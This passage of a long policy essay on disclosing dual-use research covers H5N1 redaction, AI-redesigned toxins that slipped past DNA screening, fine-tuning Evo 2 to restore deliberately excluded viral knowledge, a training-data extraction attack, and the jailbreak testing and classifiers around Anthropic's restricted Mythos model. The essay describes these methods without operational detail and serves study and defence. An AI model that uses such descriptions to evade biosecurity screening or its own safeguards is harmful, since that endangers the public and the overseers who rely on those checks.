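Redaction would have had to keep the details from attackers while supplying them to researchers. It was doubtful that it could keep them from attackers because, as NSABB noted, both research groups had used well-known techniques. Withholding the details, like withholding code, would have hindered amateurs more than experts, and amateurs would also have struggled with the laboratory work.

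The government had to decide which scientists around the world had a legitimate need for the details, and how to stop them from passing those details on. NSABB described the obstacles as largely legal. The government also started very late, when the papers were finished and editors and reviewers had already read them. The board had long held that institutions should look for dual-use problems when a project begins, and in March 2012 the government issued a similar policy for the research it funded.

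The dissenters agreed with the majority that a controlled way to share sensitive results was badly needed, so full publication did not mean the board had come to oppose redaction in principle. The board also advised against adding anything to Fouchier's paper that would help someone build a highly lethal virus that spreads through the air.

Later that year the board proposed four signs that an H5N1 paper might need redaction, delay or restricted distribution. They appear in NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012):

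- the research produces a virus that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily;
- the harm could happen soon;
- vaccines, drugs and other defences are missing, scarce or unreliable;
- misuse would take little further information, and the necessary skills and materials are easy to obtain.

A paper need not show all four signs, and one could outweigh the rest. The board admitted that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments", and its split vote supports this. There is no public record of anyone misusing the two papers. This is only mild support for the majority, because very few people could have misused them and an attempt might have stayed secret.

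### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

A scientist who wants to make a new protein usually orders the DNA for it from a specialist company. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known toxins and dangerous microbes, and examine any close match. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested whether they could use AI to get around this check.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order largely determines the chain's shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, so a design tool can generate a new chain for a given shape. The researchers compare this to paraphrasing, which changes the words of a sentence but keeps its meaning. They used freely available tools to produce thousands of versions of ricin, a well-known poison, and sent them to two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and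 Integrated DNA Technologies, whose screening software flagged almost none of them.

The companies could fix the problem for ricin within about two weeks. To see whether the repair worked more widely, the team extended the test to 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. Software predicted the shapes of about 70,000 redesigned versions, and the researchers concentrated on those closest in shape to the originals, which were the most likely to work. The repaired screening tools flagged 97% of the redesigned proteins, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a 2026 review.

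The team worked only on computers. Nobody made the altered toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins found some evidence that the design tools could not change a protein enough to evade screening and still keep it working. The original flaw may therefore have been less dangerous than the screening results suggested, although better tools could change that.

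The researchers borrowed their approach to disclosure from computer security. They told people in stages, beginning with those who could repair the software.

| Date | Who learned about the flaw |
|---|---|
| From October 2023 | A few trusted contacts, US officials and the makers of screening software |
| July 2024 | DNA companies in an industry consortium, along with details of the repair |
| December 2024 | The public, in a preliminary paper that left out sensitive details |
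| October 2025 | The public, in a fuller paper in *Science*, with the most sensitive material available on application |

This sequence was possible because the defenders could install a fix. In 2012 no comparable update could protect the world's population from a new flu virus, so delaying publication would have helped much less.

### How the tiered access works

The hardest part was deciding what to publish. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the team had written its first paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to two years working out how to release it. Some of the experts they consulted wanted everything public so that people could build defences, while others thought researchers should never share such information.

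*Science* also needed enough detail for other scientists to check the work. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that the journal rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce. In Horvitz's milder account, the reviewers asked for sensitive details that the authors had withheld. Journals do not always insist on this much detail. In 2024, for example, *Nature* published DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 without its code.

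For each item, the researchers then asked whether publishing it would help an attacker more than freely available tools already did. Using this test of marginal risk, they restored much of what they had cut from the preliminary version. The published paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), describes the flaw, the tests and the effect of the repair. The researchers gave the remaining material, in three tiers, to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

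| Tier | Why the authors held it back |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | They would save an attacker from setting up the design tools |
| The sequences with a record of which ones the screening software flagged | An attacker could also see where screening had failed |
| The code | It would supply the whole process ready to run |

Applicants must give IBBIS their name, their reason for wanting the material, and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. This partly answers Racaniello's objection about unknown scientists. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the paper's authors, says the rules are meant to identify people who should not have the data, and that most others should get it. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it refused them, and they can reply.

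Successful applicants sign an agreement that suits the tier and includes a promise not to disclose the material, which IBBIS can then release to them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement "in perpetuity", according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). The terms allow IBBIS to make material public once the danger has passed, and provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

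Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally accepted tiered access for dangerous information. The government had failed to find a way to provide such access in 2012, but this case was easier. The restricted material was computer files from one study, the DNA companies had already repaired their software, and a private donor paid for a non-profit to do the vetting. A leak like LLaMA's would also have mattered far more if the files had described a deadly airborne virus.

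### The arrangement since October 2025

Microsoft and IBBIS do not appear to have published how many people have applied for the data, how many IBBIS has refused or how long decisions take. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is too strict or too lax, or whether anyone has used the data to check the paper.

The team has used the same arrangement for a second study. In July 2026 Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether the repaired software would still recognise redesigned proteins if a customer ordered the DNA in short pieces. They cut the DNA for 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments, and added about 170,000 fragments from harmless proteins to measure false alarms. To score each tool, they used Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of both kinds of mistake:

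MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of dangerous sequences flagged, FN the number of dangerous ones missed, TN the number of harmless ones passed, and FP the number of harmless ones flagged. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

Two of the four tools performed well without changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The authors concluded that screening works against today's common design tools but would fail against tools that could make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. They again left the supporting data with IBBIS.

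The follow-up shows that the arrangement still existed nine months later, but many of its authors had also written the first paper, so it does not show how outsiders' requests are handled. Other researchers have used less formal methods. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) keeps its code and data private and offers them to "appropriate individuals" on reasonable request, subject to a review. Its availability statement names no outside committee and does not say who counts as appropriate, so applicants know less about how their requests will be judged than they would at IBBIS.

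### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. It learned to predict the next chemical letter in a genome, out of four possible letters, much as GPT-2 learned to predict the next word. It can be used to estimate the effect of a mutation or write new sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its collaborators published the model's weights, code and training data in February 2025. They included viruses that infect bacteria in the training data but left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi.

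The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, had described this kind of exclusion a few months earlier. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that leaving out data on viruses and toxins "might prevent" design tools from producing dangerous results. This approach is attractive because developers can still publish the weights. Someone who downloads a model can switch off a filter on its answers, but cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. Developers of general language models have tried the same approach with material on cyberattacks. Exclusion also hinders honest researchers, since a model trained on little data about human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines against them.

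The omission did weaken the released model. Evo 2's developers reported that it predicted the excluded viruses' genomes poorly and was no better than chance at judging mutations in the proteins of human viruses. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genetics, also found that when Evo 2's largest version wrote viral genes, only about 26% to 27% of the letters matched the real gene, compared with about 25% for random guessing. This second result is weak evidence about the omission, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and a model could write a working gene that matches few of the real one's letters.

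Because the weights are public, other people can try to put the missing knowledge back. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses of the excluded kind. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well the model predicted viral sequences, how well it judged mutations, and whether they could read a virus's capacity to cause disease from the numbers inside the model. Fine-tuning restored some of the missing ability, in some cases quickly, and improved predictions for viruses not used in the fine-tuning. Some relevant information was present even before fine-tuning, probably because viruses share patterns with the organisms in the training data.

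Black and colleagues reached a similar but more modest result in 2025. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people, then tested it on the virus that causes COVID-19, which was not among them. The model scored 0.6 at identifying mutations that help the virus escape immunity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The exclusion therefore protects against casual users but much less against someone who can fine-tune a model, because virus genomes are easy to download from public databases. Even if fine-tuning makes a model a little better at predicting viral sequences, the model may not be able to design a virus that works, and anyone who wanted to use a design would still have to make it in a laboratory.

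### Access by tiers for tools and data

NTI's *Risky Business* points out that biological models have almost none of the safeguards that large AI companies apply to chatbots, and that most users can obtain powerful protein-design tools without any check. In January 2026, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposed sorting tools into four levels of risk, with stricter checks for riskier tools. A program that predicts which proteins interact might be at the lowest level, where anyone could use it. At the highest level, users would have to document their project and work under an institution's supervision. The checks also depend on the form of access, so a developer that offers a tool through an API can admit more people than one that hands over the weights.

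NTI sorts tools into tiers based partly on their training data. Its example of a high-risk tool is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous microbes together with laboratory measurements of what those genomes do. Applying similar tiers to the data itself would limit who could get the data to fine-tune a model such as Evo 2. This would come too late for genomes that are already public. It could make more difference for new measurements of how mutations change a virus, which are expensive to produce and which a model needs to learn what makes a virus dangerous.

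A model trained on restricted data could itself be a risk, because users might be able to recover parts of the data by giving the model the start of a sequence and letting it continue. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of attack on Evo 2 in 304 runs, using viruses that infect bacteria and plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. The attacker in these tests could see only the model's output, so offering a model through an API would not by itself keep its training data secret.

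### US policy since July 2026

The US government has moved towards deciding which experiments it will fund, rather than what scientists may publish about them. Its 2024 policy combined the rules for dual-use research with those for research on microbes that might cause pandemics. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They had 120 days, but the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, did not come out until 28 July 2026.

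The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. An experiment falls under the ban if it is likely enough to change a biological agent in one of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts, and if it could seriously harm society. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules focused on a limited list of microbes, while the new policy focuses on the possible consequences of the research. The H5N1 experiments of 2011 received federal funding and changed how a virus spread, so the government would probably refuse to fund them today.

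Research that only might produce such a result can still receive funding after two reviews. A committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution weighs the benefits against the risks and approves a plan to reduce them. A single national body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for research in countries that the government considers a security concern. Laboratories without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures but do not have to.

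The national review body was due by mid-October 2026, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees. Federally funded research that might qualify as dangerous remains under the suspension that began with the 2025 order until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place.

The policy leaves decisions about publication largely to the journals. It suggests that they "consider" special reviews for papers on research that might be dangerous, and authors must describe their precautions only if a journal asks. A plan to reduce a project's risks can include warning a journal before submission, which would avoid a late surprise like the one in 2011. All of NSABB's members had agreed that a system for sharing sensitive results with approved scientists was needed, but the policy does not create one.

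Work done purely on computers remains outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make a dangerous agent that such work produced. It would therefore have allowed the Microsoft team to redesign toxins, and it would allow researchers to train a model like Evo 2 on the viruses its developers left out. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

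## Google's 2026 quantum attack estimate: proving a result without showing the method

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing researchers lowered the estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. They published the estimate but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the machine. Instead they published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the evidence for it. Two months later a French researcher published circuits of about the same size, and the designer of Google's circuits concluded that researchers should publish such work openly.

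### What the estimate says

The owner of a bitcoin has a private key, which is a secret number k, and a public key. The public key is a point on a curve, and one calculates it by adding a fixed point G to itself k times under a special rule for adding points:

public key = k × G

An ordinary computer does this quickly but has no practical way to work back from the public key to k. A large quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm, and whoever finds k can spend the coins. Elliptic-curve cryptography also protects web traffic, messages and passports. Google focused on cryptocurrencies partly because they usually offer no way to reverse a fraudulent payment.

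The resources needed for an attack depend mainly on the number of logical qubits, which are reliable quantum bits each built from hundreds of error-prone physical ones, and the number of Toffoli gates, a slow and resource-intensive basic operation. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Earlier designs did well on only one measure. Litinski's 2023 design used about 200 million gates but more than twice as many logical qubits as Google's smaller version. A recent design by Chevignard and colleagues used only about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

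Google estimated that its circuits would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the 9 million in Litinski's estimate. The comparison is rough, because Litinski assumed a machine that uses light and Google one that uses superconducting chips. To estimate the running time, Babbush and colleagues allowed 10 microseconds for each gate and added half as much again for overheads:

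70 million × 10 microseconds × 1.5 ≈ 18 minutes

Half of the calculation does not depend on the victim's public key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish about 9 minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a payment, which might give the attacker time to redirect it.

Nobody has such a machine. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* puts the record in July 2026 at just under 100 logical qubits.

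### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. The friend says whether he swapped them. If the balls were really the same, the friend could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts:

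(1/2)^20 ≈ 1/1,000,000

After 20 correct answers the man can be confident that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

Google's proof concerns a computer program, and a verifier can check it without exchanging messages with Google. The researchers ran a public checking program on their secret circuit using SP1, software that produces a short proof that a program ran correctly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) illustrates this with a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the answer was 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

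Google's checking program does four things:

1. It computes a digital fingerprint of the circuit, which ties the proof to one particular file.
2. It uses the contents of that file to generate 9,024 random test problems, so Google could not simply pick easy ones.
3. It simulates the circuit on every problem and checks the answers. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit performs ordinary arithmetic, one problem at a time.
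4. It counts the qubits and gates and checks that they are within the stated limits.

### What Google proved and what it did not

The proof covers only the part of the attack that takes the most computation, a circuit that adds two points on the curve, though Google's announcement could give the impression that it covers the whole attack. Google proved that it had one such circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

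An attack uses this circuit 28 times. The algorithm works with two 256-bit numbers and handles 16 bits at a time, which would take 32 additions, but known shortcuts remove four. Each addition also needs three table look-ups, costing 2^16 gates each:

total gates = 28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 81 million

The result is within Google's published limit of 90 million. The proof leaves out this step, but the gap is small because the step relies on published methods that other researchers can check.

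The proof also allows for some wrong answers. If a circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most:

(1 − 0.01)^9,024 ≈ 2^−130

Shor's algorithm can tolerate occasional errors, but Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026) calls for a formal analysis of how errors would build up over 28 additions. Such errors probably matter little to the warning, since an attacker whose first attempt failed could try again.

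The physical estimate is much less certain than the gate count. Google assumed that half a million qubits could work together with an error rate of about one in a thousand, which engineers have achieved only on small systems. The proof is about a circuit and can't establish that anyone will build the machine. It also uses elliptic curves, so a future quantum computer could forge a proof like it.

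### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's team had previously published its quantum attacks in full, including its circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used form of cryptography. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls finding the improvement about a year earlier and then meeting "pushback on the wisdom of publishing" for the first time. The concern was that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography before quantum computers arrived, and details of a better attack might then help attackers more than defenders, so the team compromised by using a zero-knowledge proof.

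Babbush and colleagues still wanted to publish the numbers, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off preparing for it. They also thought an unsupported estimate could itself do harm by undermining confidence in a currency, so they needed evidence that outsiders could check.

Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google consulted the US government, but they do not say which agencies were involved or what they advised. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the affected cryptocurrencies, and the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh co-wrote the paper. The acknowledgements thank specialists for discussing the estimates, the risks to cryptocurrencies and the proof, but do not say whether any of them advised on withholding the circuits.

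### Comparison with coordinated disclosure

Babbush and Neven justified the decision by citing computer security practice rather than the AI Principles that Google had applied to lip reading. In coordinated disclosure, security researchers let a vendor fix a flaw before they tell the public. Many set a strict deadline so that the vendor cannot delay indefinitely. According to Trail of Bits, a security company, current best practice is to publish the technical details 30 days after a fix is available, so that users have time to install the fix.

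Google likewise warned about a weakness while withholding how to exploit it. But no single vendor can repair elliptic-curve cryptography. Replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, already exist, but thousands of organisations have to install them, and the users of a cryptocurrency have to agree on the change. Some coins may never move to the new system because their owners have lost the keys. About 1.7 million bitcoins are in an old format that exposes the public key.

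Google also set no date for releasing the circuits. Babbush and colleagues pointed out that security researchers often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix. That is a good reason for a long delay, but it does not explain why Google left out the kind of endpoint NSABB had asked for in biology. Google could, for example, have tied release to its own 2029 target for moving to post-quantum cryptography.

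### The reaction and the forged proof

The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson was sympathetic. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he attributed the decision to caution and compared it to the physicists Frisch and Peierls's decision not to publish their 1940 calculation of how much uranium a chain reaction needed.

Others were doubtful. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a thread on a post-quantum cryptography mailing list, Simon (2026) asked whether anyone had independently reviewed the claim. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, replied that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. Jeffrey Burdges saw "clearly no responsible disclosure concern", because a well-funded attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. Burdges suspected that the proof was meant to attract attention and gain time for further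 papers.

Burdges's point about attackers is persuasive. Secrecy mainly hinders amateurs, and no amateur will own one of the first large quantum computers. The organisations able to run the attack could probably also design the circuits.

Symbolic Software, a cryptography company, considered Google's reasons legitimate but worried about the precedent. Outsiders could verify the one statement Google chose to prove, but could not look for mistakes in the circuit design or improve it. Even without the circuits, Google's warning influenced the company, which advised its clients to use post-quantum cryptography in all new systems because preparing too early costs much less than preparing too late.

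On 17 April Trail of Bits showed that Google's checking program would accept a false claim. Keegan Ryan produced a valid-looking proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit used almost 6 million. Ryan exploited two mistakes in the program. An invalid instruction code made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit as both input and output, which allowed the circuit to erase information. A real quantum circuit cannot do that so easily.

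Google fixed the program, and the mistakes did not affect Google's scientific claims. But the episode weakens Ivezic's comparison with peer review, because the proof was only as reliable as the program that checked it. Ryan found the mistakes because Google had published that program with good documentation. A developer who uses this method should therefore publish everything except the secret.

### How others rebuilt and improved the circuits

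At the start of June, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, described circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer gates, and released the code. Bischoff writes that Google's secret lasted only a few days, but *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) puts it at 63 days.

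Schrottenloher found the main idea in an earlier paper by Google researchers. The hardest step in adding two points is a kind of division, which programmers usually do with Euclid's algorithm, a long series of subtractions and halvings. The earlier paper, on a different quantum algorithm, explained how to save qubits by recording the choices made during these steps compactly and replaying them later. Gidney admits that the team knew anyone could read its previous papers and "put two and two together". An author who wants to keep one result secret may also have to withhold other work that uses the same techniques.

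A public contest then went further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. A program scored each entry, and entrants could build on one another's circuits.

| Point-addition circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million |
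| Google, fewer gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest, best score by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| Contest, version adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The best score was less than half that of Google's low-gate circuit, but the contest task was easier because one of the two points was known in advance. The adapted version works without this advantage and still beats Google's limits, and it gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) notes that Google's true figures could be lower than its limits. In October, Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026) reported a circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's gate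 limit.

Gidney thinks secrecy made this work more likely. Announcing a hidden solution drew many new people to a small field and showed them that a solution existed. It also revealed to any government or criminal whom to threaten for the details. OpenAI may have had a similar effect when it withheld GPT-2. Trail of Bits, by contrast, says detailed papers are easier to improve on, so publishing the circuits might have led to the same improvements even sooner.

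The method had to stay secret until somebody built a suitable quantum computer, probably years later, for withholding it to protect anyone, but it stayed secret for only two months. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and now says, "We should just publish openly."

### Which AI results could developers certify this way?

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that a program can check. An AI developer could in principle prove that a secret attack breaks into a particular piece of software, that a secret mathematical proof passes a proof-checking program, or that a model with a given fingerprint reaches a given score on a public test. For example, Google could have proved V2P's 40.9% word error rate on its test clips without releasing the weights.

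Such a test score would be weaker evidence than Google's quantum proof. A program can generate new point-addition problems and solve them, but it cannot generate new videos of real speakers with correct transcripts. A developer might have trained the model on the test clips, or chosen clips that suited it. To rule this out, outsiders would have to supply new clips after the developer had published the model's fingerprint.

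The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat*, by Succinct, the company that makes SP1, says such a disclosure was impractical even two years earlier. Google's proof covered several billion computer instructions. The full GPT-2 model does roughly 3 billion arithmetic operations to produce a single word, so proving a long test of a much larger model the same way would take an enormous amount of computation. Specialised methods might reduce that amount.

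A training method is harder to certify than a finished model. With an enormous amount of computation, a developer could prove that one training run produced one model, but not that the method would work on other data. Broad claims, such as that a model is safe or could help a novice make a weapon, can't be proved this way unless someone first turns them into a precise test, and even then the proof would cover only the test. A proof that Google has a lip reader also wouldn't help a hospital patient who cannot speak and needs to use it.

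AI may also make it faster to rediscover the methods that this technique is best suited to hide. If a program can check a claim, AI agents can use a similar program to score their own attempts, as they did in the contest. Publishing such a proof therefore gives competitors a precise target and an automatic way to tell when they have reached it.

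## Models released only to selected users, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but gave it to only about 40 organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Two months later Anthropic released a similar model to everyone, with filters that pass hacking requests to a weaker model. OpenAI let security specialists apply for a model with fewer restrictions. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to remove some of the hacking skill from its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights.

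These companies had to judge general-purpose models, whereas the lip-reading paper that Google's reviewers judged in 2018 described one technique with a few obvious uses. A general-purpose model may help one person repair a website and another break into it. Even its makers don't know how well it does either until they test it, so decisions about release have come to depend on test results.

### Capability thresholds

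A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or limit release. Large AI companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their plans for handling the most severe risks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattack ability. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model even during development.

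Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. DeepMind runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching this level. Before releasing a model that has reached it, the company must make a reasoned case that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

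Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, though version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four for other dangers. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

| Danger | Level that triggers action | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Filters, checks on users exempt from the filters, protection against theft of the weights |
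| New types of chemical or biological weapon | The model gives a well-funded team what it would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists to provide | Protections at least as strong, covering more subjects |
| Sabotage by the AI itself | A widely trusted system could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Public reports on the model's abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk |
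| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, outside review |

Anthropic defines a doubling in speed as two years of ordinary progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also become three times as efficient, their effective resources grow ninefold in a year. At double speed, the growth would be:

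(3 × 3)² = 81 times in a year

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking skill, but it had not published what level of skill would lead it to restrict a model. Anthropic could act without waiting for an agreed test, but outsiders had no written standard for predicting whether it would restrict the next model.

### From a test score to a decision

The thresholds describe harm in the world, while a test measures performance on exercises, so somebody has to judge what a score means. In June 2026 Anthropic used four tests of cyber ability. In one of them, a model earns 0.2 points for making a program crash and up to 1 point for taking control of it, and its score is the average over many attempts. A model that crashes the program every time scores 0.2. A model that takes control once in five attempts and otherwise achieves nothing has the same score:

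(1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.2

The second model is far more useful to a criminal, who needs to succeed only once.

Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences at Anthropic than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

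Anthropic still promises to delay its most advanced models if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay them if all its main competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In other cases, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the company explains its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. If the decision relies heavily on the fact that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, which Anthropic treats as a question of marginal risk, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report.

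This reasoning risks becoming circular, because each company can point to the others. OpenAI's framework likewise allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Disclosure helps the public understand the danger but does not prevent the release.

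### The Mythos preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 through its Project Glasswing programme. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks that year and wanted technology and security firms to strengthen their defences first. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The main evidence he reported was that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He expected such abilities to spread before long and thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

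Thousands of real flaws in widely used software would be stronger evidence than a high test score. But nobody could safely publish the details until vendors had fixed the flaws, so at first outsiders largely had to trust Anthropic's count.

According to ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing*, the first group was 40 cybersecurity and critical infrastructure firms. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of the model. It chose organisations that could repair or protect important software, and later said it was working with the US government on the programme. The programme resembled a 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) has kept on its policy page. Under that plan, partners who needed looser safeguards would be vetted for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use.

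Safety may not have been the only reason for limiting access to a small group. ABI Research also mentioned Anthropic's limited computing power, which would have made it hard to serve the public in any case.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the first model card Anthropic had published without putting the model on sale. Google had published its lip-reading method in detail and kept the system, whereas Anthropic published mostly measurements. Defenders could learn from these what to expect, but competitors got little help in building a similar model.

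Much less is public about what the defenders achieved. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its models had helped them secure "critically important software", but did not say how many flaws the defenders had repaired. That number matters more than how many the model found, because a known flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

### One model, two names

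On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient.

Anthropic said the safeguards had improved. Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Other classifiers detect attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training a new model on its answers. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also catch some harmless requests. They activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but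 at first they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, which seriously restricted scientists. Anthropic later reduced these false alarms.

The company also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, even for business customers, to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Shevlane had identified such a loss of privacy as a drawback of structured access.

Anthropic tested the safeguards by asking people to get around them. The most serious failure would be a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Outsiders who took part in a paid search found none in more than 1,000 hours. If such searchers succeed at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is:

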